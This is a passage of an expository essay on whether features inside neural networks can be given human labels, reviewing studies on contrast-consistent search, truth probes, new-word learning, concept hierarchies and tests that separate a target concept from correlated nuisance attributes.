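Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) gives a different reason for scepticism. A linguist without a dictionary hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so "gavagai" might mean those. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same". If the linguist translated the speaker's word as "belongs with" instead, "gavagai" could still mean rabbit parts. Quine's conclusion, known as the indeterminacy of translation, was that incompatible translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

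Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate position in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They hold that evidence narrows the possible interpretations of a network to a set that nobody can tell apart using the available interactions. A new kind of interaction may then divide that set. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up does not reveal the difference, but holding a magnet near them does.

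The same problem arises when researchers look for features. Suppose an autoencoder has one entry for speech, with activity *s*, and another for music, with activity *m*. It could have these two entries instead:

*u* = (*s* + *m*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *m*)/√2

Since *s* and *m* can be calculated from *u* and *v*, the autoencoder would rebuild the activations equally well from either pair. But neither *u* nor *v* represents only speech or only music.

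A sparse autoencoder can choose between the original and mixed entries because its training penalises their total activity. For a recording of speech alone, with *s* = 3 and *m* = 0, the total is 3 for the original entries and about 2.1 + 2.1 = 4.2 for the mixed ones, so training favours the original entries. But if *s* and *m* were equal in every recording, such as *s* = 3 and *m* = 3, the totals would be 6 and about 4.2, and training would favour the mixture. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues say that their method will not recover sentiment or topic separately if the two always change together in the data.

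How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone steering a model may only need to find the group of directions that related concepts share, while someone editing a single piece of knowledge needs to separate the directions within that group. Researchers also tend to describe their results ambiguously. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported.

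If a new interaction separates two readings of a feature, that is evidence against the claim that they are inseparable. For example, the word "coffin" separated two readings of the coffee feature from layer 29.

Quine's stronger claim is harder to test because someone can keep a rival reading by changing how they interpret other terms. In a network, though, each such change is a claim about another feature, for example that a feature labelled "same" really represents "belongs with", and researchers can test that claim too. If no possible interaction could separate two readings, both would give the same predictions about the network. Joshi and colleagues would treat them as equivalent for their purposes, and someone choosing a label could use either.

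### Meaning as use in the network

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2024 essay against what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a network's computation consists entirely of operations on directions in its activations, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole network. Smith accepts that researchers have found many directions that represent something, but doubts that such directions account for everything a network does.

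One of Smith's reasons comes from Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Smith applies this idea to features, using the example of a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The counter has a precise function, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who only compared its values with the input would have trouble working out what it was for. A network might contain similar internal variables.

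Smith also describes a case from real networks. Small language models need to track whether a noun is singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, such as "The keys that the man lost were on the table". Several sparse autoencoder features seemed to do this. But when Smith looked at the passages from a large dataset that activated them most strongly, many seemed to have a more specific role. A label based on those passages would have missed what the features did in the relative clauses.

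This is a good argument against giving a feature one label for every context. It is a weaker argument against human labels in general, because "counter" and "plural" are both human concepts. A researcher who understood the rest of the computation could use both labels, as long as they specified which task each one applied to.

Smith also doubts the idea of a single concept. It isn't clear, for instance, whether "dog" is one simple concept or a combination of "greyhound" and all the other breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with six directions, three for colours and three for shapes. A large enough autoencoder might instead find nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each feature's label would fit its examples, but the list wouldn't show how the network combines colours with shapes.

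A feature that had the same role in many tasks would count against Smith's claim about context. A researcher could take a feature that seems to record whether a noun is plural in relative clauses, and swap its singular and plural values in other tasks, such as choosing between "it" and "they" or answering whether one person arrived or several. If each swap had the effect expected from a change of number, a single label would be enough for all these tasks.

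### Knowledge without a feature

In some cases there may be no feature to label. Smith draws here on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. A system represents something explicitly if some part of the system stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet can stand for a price. A system represents something tacitly if the system as a whole behaves as if it knew the thing, but no part stands for it.

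Dennett argues that some knowledge must be tacit because explanations have to end somewhere. If someone says that a chess player chooses a move by picturing the board, they still have to explain how the player gets from the picture to the move. Adding another representation would raise the same question, so at some point a process must work without consulting one. A network might similarly move its knights correctly through many small heuristics, with no part that represents the rule for knights.

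Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible future moves. It might rank one move above another because of a search 200 moves deep. In a sense, it would know that the first move is better, but it might have no part that represents the reason.

Finding an explicit feature may also leave much unexplained. The Arabic feature described earlier partly explains how a network stores the information that a text is in Arabic, but not how the network recognises Arabic. It might detect only letters of the alphabet, or it might use grammar as well.

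Smith later thought the essay had been too cautious and that its title should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. Smith also came to think that the problem of endless explanations refuted versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has one human meaning. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature, we still need to explain how activating that feature produces the understanding. Smith still sees sparse autoencoders as useful for exploring a network, but not as a way to find its true variables.

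This objection works against the view that a feature by itself explains understanding, but it doesn't show that features have no content. A line on a map represents a river without understanding anything, and people who know how to use the map can say what the line represents.

If changing one internal state made a chess network follow a different rule for moving knights, the same one in every position, and affected nothing else, this would be strong evidence that the network represented the original rule explicitly. Failing to find such a state would be much weaker evidence that it did not, since researchers might have looked in the wrong place or for the wrong kind of pattern. The features might also exist but make no sense to people.

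### Concepts that people have no word for

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. One of their examples is move 37 in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. The program may have recognised a pattern that people had not thought of, but nobody has yet explained what it was.

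Better evidence comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe a study in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts, even where an existing word seems to fit. One such case is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI found and named in 2017, whose activity correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind researchers that the unit's concept probably differs from the human one in ways they have yet to discover.

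They also teach language models new words. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, they had Google's model Gemma score its own answers, and trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu in one case, and it scored these answers 3.2 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely good" answers, the average was 3.8.

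A new word may not be necessary if a description in plain English works just as well. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), using seven new words for things such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, the new words took Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and used its description in place of the word. The descriptions took it 83% of the way on average, but the results varied widely between words. For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, the word took it 103% of the way and the description 32%.

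People had chosen all seven concepts in advance, so the experiment did not test whether models have concepts that people don't. It did produce one very odd label, however. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would read "lack" as a request to be brief, so the label would have misled people even though the concept was an ordinary human one.

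The case for concepts without words would be much weaker if descriptions in existing words could always replace the new words, even in tasks that nobody had used to write the descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if the description is long enough, but they argue that a single word is much more convenient, just as saying "house" is easier than describing one each time. If convenience is the only advantage of a new word, though, a feature can be labeled with a paragraph of existing words instead.

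A more radical sceptic might say that people cannot understand some of a network's concepts at all. To support this, researchers would need to find a concept that helps predict what the network does but that experts cannot learn, however well they are taught. The grandmasters' success is evidence that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts.

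## Do logical and relational constraints pick out one concept?

The substitution test requires a feature that somebody has already found and labelled. A researcher can instead start with a concept, list how it relates to other concepts, and search the network for a feature that stands in those relations. This works only if the researcher can list the concept's relations and only one feature fits the list. If several fit, the search may return the wrong one.

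### Ramsey's method

The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to state a scientific theory without using the terms that the theory itself introduces. In an essay on finding concepts in networks, Hänni borrows an example from Wikipedia, a toy theory with three claims: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who doesn't know the words "electron" and "charge" can replace them with variables:

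There are an X and a Y such that Xs have Y, things with Y tickle you, and Xs cause lightning.

"Electron" then means whatever X has to be for this to be true, and "charge" means whatever Y has to be. The definition explains both terms at once, using only words the person already knows.

Things other than electrons may also fit the toy theory. Storm clouds have raindrops, things with raindrops on them might well tickle you, and storm clouds cause lightning. So the theory needs more claims to distinguish electrons from storm clouds.

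Hänni expects that some contrived meaning will satisfy almost any theory, and suggests considering only the features a network has learned. Training presumably produced those features because they helped with the network's task, so fewer of them should be contrived.

To search for a concept using relations, the researcher turns each relation into a number that measures how badly a candidate feature violates it, adds these numbers to get a loss, and looks for the feature with the lowest loss. Ordinary probes fit the same scheme, because a labelled example is also a relation that the feature must satisfy (it must classify "2 + 2 = 4" as true). But a probe may need thousands of labels, while this kind of search uses a few general rules. Hänni argues that if a few rules are enough to find a concept, it must be a very natural one for the network.

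### Two rules for truth

Hänni's main example is contrast-consistent search, a method introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). It is meant to find what a language model represents as true, even when the model's output is false, without being given any correct answers.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, and a probe turns the activations for each into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the average, over all the questions, of

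[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. Here is the loss on the question about cats for five invented candidates.

| Candidate | *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
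|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts "Yes", rejects "No" | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Rejects both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| Rejects "Yes", accepts "No" | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |

The first candidate is right about cats and the last is wrong, but they have the same loss. The method therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with each group treated as the true one and reported the higher figure, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

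A probe could also get a low loss by detecting only whether a text ends in "Yes". It could give 0.99 to the "Yes" text and 0.01 to the "No" text for every question, with a loss of 0.0001. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

The researchers tested the method on six language models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of these sets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for any general preference for one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. The method also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When they put a list of absurd answers before each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, for example), the direct accuracy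 of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, putting correct answers before the questions had a similar effect on the models, so the list may simply have confused UnifiedQA.

In the same paper, Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations for each question and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This method used no rule about probabilities, and its accuracy was 70.1%. That suggests the two rules contributed little to the result above, which in 2022 looked like good evidence that they were enough to find truth.

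### Other features that obey both rules

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy both rules for any division of the questions into two groups, such as those with an odd and those with an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 for the questions in one group and 0 for those in the other, and let the probe give *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term is then [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

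This proves only that such a probe could exist. A linear probe might be unable to compute most of these divisions from the activations, or training might never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice.

They turned each film review into a pair of texts, one saying the review was positive and the other saying it was negative. In one experiment they added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each pair. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes predicted the random word perfectly. A probe that detected only "Banana" would not have satisfied the rules, since both texts in a pair end in the same word. It had to respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "Shed" or "negative" with "Banana". Nobody would list that combination as a natural concept, so the result casts some doubt on Hänni's hope that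 learned features will exclude contrived concepts.

In a more realistic experiment, the texts included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word for the answer.

A third experiment did not include Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to identify the text's topic, and earlier examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

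*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers an explanation for such results. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts in each pair, which is the "Yes" or "No" at the end. The search then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be truth.

Sometimes subtracting the averages doesn't even remove the first difference. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied the method to plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In one layer of the language model LLaMA 30B, the loss was only 0.003, but the accuracy was 56.8%. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". It gave an average of 0.990 to statements without a negation and 0.012 to those with one, although about half of each kind were true.

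### Adding more logic

One could reply that two rules are too few. Hänni proposes adding the other laws of logic and probability, and Burns and colleagues point out that a rule for "and" would determine which group of answers is the true one. We can compare three sets of answers for the statements "The Earth is round" and "The Moon landing was staged".

| Statement | The truth | The truth reversed | A conspiracy theorist |
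|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is round" | true | false | false |
| "The Moon landing was staged" | false | true | true |
| Both, joined by "and" | false | true | false |
| Both, joined by "or" | true | false | true |

The reversed answers break the rules, since an "and" statement with a false part cannot be true. But the conspiracy theorist's answers satisfy every rule. If *n* statements have no logical connection to each other, all 2ⁿ sets of true-or-false answers are consistent, or 1,024 for ten statements, because each set describes a way the world could have been.

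Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the laws of probability can't isolate truth either. One rival concept they consider is "true and commonly believed". For any statement, the probability that it is both and the probability that it is not both add up to one. This argument doesn't quite apply to contrast-consistent search, which compares a statement with its own negation. An obscure truth isn't commonly believed and its negation isn't true, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give both a probability near 0, with a loss of about 1. "Believed by most people" is a more serious rival. If most people have made up their minds about a question, they accept one answer and reject the other, as contrast-consistent search requires.

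Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to remain however many consistency rules researchers add. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. If these beliefs are consistent, the features for them will satisfy the rules just as well as a feature for truth does.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes confuse truth with somebody's beliefs. Their probes had learned from labelled examples, so the test concerns the rival and not the search method. They told Llama 3.3 70B to play a character who privately held a false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and then checked how the probes scored true and false answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true answer than to a randomly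 chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Four of the probes from earlier work scored 0.99 or more, four scored between 0.62 and 0.79, and one ranked the answers completely backwards. A character's belief is therefore a plausible alternative to truth as the concept represented by some of the probes, but not all of them. A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues scored 1.000. Its training data included questions where the model's instructions required a false answer but the label still followed the facts. Those labels gave the probe information for distinguishing the truth from what the instructions required, which more logical constraints would not have supplied.

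### Utility

The rules for utility (how much an agent values an outcome) have the same weakness. Suppose a language model can compare lotteries, and a researcher wants to find the feature for its preferences. One rule is that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For an even chance of an apple or a slice of cake:

U(lottery) = ½ U(apple) + ½ U(cake)

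If the apple has 80 calories and the cake 400, the expected number of calories is ½ × 80 + ½ × 400 = 240. Calories therefore satisfy the rule perfectly, even if the model would always choose the apple. Price and weight satisfy it too. Hänni concedes that the rules hold for the expectation of any random variable, and suggests prompting or training the model to make its preferences more prominent. After the experiments with Alice, relying on prominence does not seem safe.

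Another rule Hänni proposes would do more to distinguish value from calories. If a system picks the best of several options, the value of its present situation should equal the highest value among those options. Calories would not satisfy this rule whenever the system chose the apple over the cake.

### Truth probes on "not", "and" and "or"

Logic can help show that a proposed truth feature is wrong, even if it can't pick out the right one. A feature for truth should separate true statements from false ones even when they contain "not".

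Levinstein and Herrmann found that some probes failed this test badly. They trained probes on labelled statements without negations, on topics such as animals and cities, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right about 81% to 83% of the facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. When they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

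Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements more to the language models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with a version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. So more capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. But success required only an AUROC above 0.5, which a probe could reach while making many mistakes.

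Bao and colleagues tested "and" and "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, using probes trained on single statements with and without negations. All the probes did better than chance on both kinds of compound statement. On three topics, they did clearly better with "and" than with "or".

These results don't show that the activations reflect the difference between "and" and "or", because a probe that only counts the true parts of a statement would rank each type perfectly. Among "and" statements, the true ones score 2 and the false ones 1 or 0. Among "or" statements, the true ones score 2 or 1 and the false ones 0. A better test would join a true statement and a false one, once with "and" and once with "or". A feature for truth should score the "or" version higher, but a counter gives both versions 1.

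Bao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the probes themselves created the distinction between true and false. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The researchers did not test whether the model uses the direction, and they suspect that the direction partly reflects what people widely believe.

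### Categories

Truth has few relations beyond logical ones, but ordinary concepts belong to hierarchies. For example, Tokyo is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies such relations for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four language models.

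Using sentences such as "Tokyo is part of Japan", they estimated a linear map from the activations at "Tokyo" in one layer to those at "Japan" in a later layer. They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan". To predict where a place belongs, they chose the larger place whose direction had the largest dot product with the smaller place's activations. They estimated the map on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on places in Asia and Africa.

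With Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction was right 75% of the time on average across the five kinds of hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the directions affected the output by subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one. For Paris, they might replace "part of France" with "part of Germany" and check whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. This worked in 56% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random directions of the same length.

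Directions that predict a relation accurately can still have little effect in interventions. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the predictions were right 80% of the time, but the interventions succeeded only 12% of the time. For research topics, interventions succeeded less than 20% of the time in every model. A search that tested only predictions would have accepted these directions.

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing one relation changed others that follow from it. They moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco by changing only the direction for the country, and the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. That edit succeeded, but with Llama 3.1 8B, when the new country was on another continent, the country changed in only 30% of cases, while the region changed in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent should not have changed twice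 as often as the country if the model had inferred it from the new country, so the direction for a country probably also carries information about its part of the world.

They also compared the overall shapes of the hierarchies inside the models, using a method that tracks how points join into clusters and loops as the circle around each point widens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a baseline such as ordinary text or random numbers. This comparison is coarse, but it suggests that a researcher could not tell from a hierarchy's general shape whether its members are animals or jobs.

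### Matching whole systems without labels

All the same, relations can sometimes identify things very precisely, as experiments on matching one whole system of concepts with another show. Take three unlabelled items, *a*, *b* and *c*, in one system and three more, *p*, *q* and *r*, in another, with these distances between them:

*a*–*b*: 1, *b*–*c*: 4, *a*–*c*: 5

*p*–*r*: 1, *p*–*q*: 4, *q*–*r*: 5

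Only one matching keeps every distance the same: *a* with *r*, *b* with *p*, and *c* with *q*. Anyone who knows that *r* means "dog" can then label *a*.

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, wrote a program that does this when the match is less obvious. In their simulations, the program could find translations between systems using only the similarities among concepts within each system. It did especially well when it combined these similarities with information from outside the systems, which fits Block's view that meaning has two factors.

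Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, applied a similar idea to how children might learn words. They argue that a concept has a distinctive position among other concepts, and that this position is similar in systems based on images and systems based on text. On their account, matching concepts between the two systems gets easier as the number of concepts grows. That makes sense because a system of *n* concepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise distances, so ten concepts have 45 and a hundred have 4,950.

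Text embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise a passage, and different models produce very different lists for the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between embedding models without any data showing which lists came from the same passage. They then gave it a list from one model and compared its translation with the other model's lists for 8,192 passages. For one pair of models, the closest list was the right one 99% of the time. Two simpler methods almost never found the right list. A later paper, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), tackles the same problem with linear transformations.

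This is much better than anything contrast-consistent search achieved, but the task was easier in one respect. The translator had a second system to compare with the first, and both came from models trained on human text. A researcher labelling features has no complete map of human concepts to use as the second system. The translator also matched two models' summaries of the same passage, and a direction inside a network may not have such a close counterpart.

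### Why symmetry matters

In the three-item example, the match was unique because the three distances were different. If they had all been 4, all six ways of matching the items would have worked equally well.

A slightly larger example shows what kind of relation helps. Suppose a network has four features, one each for north, east, south and west, and a researcher doesn't know which is which. We can picture the features as the corners of a square, in compass order, with opposite directions diagonally across from each other. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the corners.

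| What the researcher knows about the features | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Which features are opposites | 8 |
| Which feature comes next clockwise | 4 |
| Which are opposites, and which is where the sun rises | 2 |
| Which comes next clockwise, and which is where the sun rises | 1 |

Knowing the opposites leaves eight labellings because the researcher can turn the square or flip it over without separating any pair of opposites. Flipping reverses the clockwise order, so knowing that order rules it out. The researcher can still turn the square, even if the clockwise rule is stated for all four corners, because every corner has the same relations to the others. The sunrise breaks this symmetry by connecting one corner to something outside the square.

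In contrast-consistent search, exchanging truth and falsehood leaves the loss unchanged. The connective "and" breaks this symmetry because it treats truth and falsehood differently.

Breaking the symmetry doesn't rule out a second copy of the whole pattern. A clock face also has four positions in clockwise order, at 12, 3, 6 and 9. If a daily event, such as the end of school, happens at 3, a search that uses only the form of the relations could pick out the clock instead of the compass. The conspiracy theorist's beliefs are likewise a second copy of the truth's logical pattern.

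### How many relations, and of what kind

None of these studies gives a minimum number of relations, but a rough estimate is possible. If a researcher starts with about 32,000 candidate features, as in the autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, and each relation excludes half of the remaining candidates, 15 relations leave about one, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. A relation that few candidates satisfy would exclude more than half, and one that largely repeats an earlier relation would exclude hardly any.

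The two rules of contrast-consistent search are too few to pick out one concept. Even if they were applied to more questions, the beliefs of a consistent character would still satisfy them. Matching succeeded in the embedding test, which used far more information. Its 8,192 passages have more than 33 million distances between them, though nobody has shown that the translator needed that many.

The kind of relation matters at least as much as the number of relations. One-way relations, such as "is part of", are more useful than symmetrical ones, such as "is the opposite of". A list should also mix several types of relation. *ABSURDIST II* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2004) extends the earlier matching program to handle such mixtures, including one-way relations. Some relations should connect the concept to things outside its own group, such as east to the sunrise or utility to choices.

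For truth, the most useful additions are probably labelled answers to questions on which the truth and its rivals disagree. Nora is wrong about 7 × 6, so a label for "7 × 6 = 42" excludes her beliefs. A label for "2 + 2 = 4" excludes them only if she is wrong about that too. But researchers can choose such questions only for rivals that somebody has already thought of, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are many more.

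## Can tests separate a concept from others that usually accompany it?

Restaurants with good service often have good food too, so a feature labelled "good service" may respond partly to praise of the food. Nobody would notice this on most reviews.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls an accompanying property like this a nuisance attribute, and gives a short proof that accuracy cannot rule it out. Let *T* be 1 if a review describes good service and 0 if it describes bad service, and let *N* be 1 or 0 for good or bad food. Now compare two scores, *s*₁ = *T* and *s*₂ = *T* + α*N*, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the scores are:

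| Service | Food | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review of good service above every review of bad service, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. A cut-off at 0.8 also classifies every review correctly with either score. But if a reviewer changes only their opinion of the food, *s*₁ stays the same and *s*₂ moves by 0.6.

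### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods, such as ratings by parents and ratings by teachers, and comparing all the correlations.

Suppose a questionnaire and a teacher's rating both measure anxiety in the same pupils, and their results correlate at 0.6. This is convergent evidence, because two different methods of measuring the same trait agree. But if the anxiety questionnaire correlates at 0.9 with a questionnaire about depression, the discriminant evidence is poor. The anxiety questionnaire may instead measure general unhappiness, or a habit of ticking high numbers.

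Some correlation between the two questionnaires would be acceptable, since anxious pupils may well be depressed more often than others. Klein therefore allows a feature's score to correlate with the nuisance, as long as the score does not depend on the nuisance once the target is held fixed. For example, a service score should change when the service changes, but not when only the food does.

### Editing only the food

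Klein tested probes on four pairs of target and nuisance:

| Text | Target | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Words such as "not" and "never" |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Words such as "I" and "my" |

The probes read activations from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein used standard methods to build 70 probes for each pair and model. In the main experiment, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training examples. This rate is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women.

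Klein measured the effect of the nuisance alone by using pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance. People had written the edited restaurant reviews, and a language model edited the other texts, for example by changing a nurse's first name and pronouns or by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then checked the edits, and Klein kept only those both accepted, including 86 of the 210 edits to the restaurant reviews. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to see how much a score changes when nothing relevant has changed.

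The main measure is the average change in the score divided by the gap between the two target classes' average scores. If reviews of good service averaged 10 and reviews of bad service averaged 0, a result of 0.54 would mean that changing the opinion of the food moved the service score by an average of 5.4.

Nine Qwen probes were statistically as accurate on service as the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.966. Changing only the food moved their scores by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap, compared with 0.25 to 0.63 for Gemma. For the biographies, 65 Qwen probes were as accurate as the best, and changing the person's gender moved their scores by 0.09 to 0.42. Negation had little effect on any of the accurate probes. The placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

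The convergent evidence for these probes was good. When the edit changed the service instead, the scores of all the most accurate probes moved by between 0.84 and 1.19 of the gap, about as much as they should. A researcher who ran only this test would have approved them all. Accuracy didn't consistently predict sensitivity to the nuisance either, since more accurate probes were less sensitive in some settings and more sensitive in others.

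An easier test, which needs no edited text, uses only reviews that are positive about the service and negative about the food, or the reverse. On these, the most accurate Qwen probes had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. This test also has a weakness, because a score that measured only how bad the food was would be perfect on such reviews.

### Changing the training data and erasing the nuisance

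In the two Amazon settings, once the training examples linked the first person to negative opinions, the probes came to depend on it at least as much as on negation. Yet in ordinary reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while "I" and "my" are equally common in both. This suggests that the sensitivity comes from the link in the training examples rather than from a nuisance's natural link with the target.

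Klein also trained probes on examples where the nuisance agreed with the target only half the time. For the biographies and the Amazon reviews, the average effect of a nuisance edit then fell to 0.08 or less in either direction. It fell less for restaurant reviews, where nuisance edits still moved the most accurate Qwen probes' scores by 0.02 to 0.28. Individual scores changed more than the averages because some rose and others fell. When the food changed, individual service scores typically moved by 0.25, but the average change was typically only 0.07.

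Another remedy is to remove the unwanted concept from the activations. Klein found the directions along which activations differed between good and bad food while the service stayed the same, removed them, and trained a new service probe on what was left. For Qwen, this reduced the effect of food on the service score from 0.83 to 0.34. The same method reduced the effect of gender on the occupation score from 0.22 to 0.07. AUROC fell by less than 0.01 in both cases.

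Erasure probably cannot fully separate service from food, because their directions overlap. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.65 and 0.83. Both remedies also require somebody to identify the nuisance first. A service score that doesn't depend on the food might still depend on the price or the reviewer's mood.

Klein's edits change the text, so they show what a score tracks and not what the network does with it.

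### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Researchers can apply the same two standards inside the network by using interventions. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose somebody has proposed a feature for the continent a city is in. The researcher runs the language model Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of", but sets the feature to the value it has when the model reads a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The share of swaps that succeed is the Cause score. The researcher then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", and the share of other facts that survive in this way is the Iso score (for "isolate"). The overall score is

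½ × (Cause + Iso)

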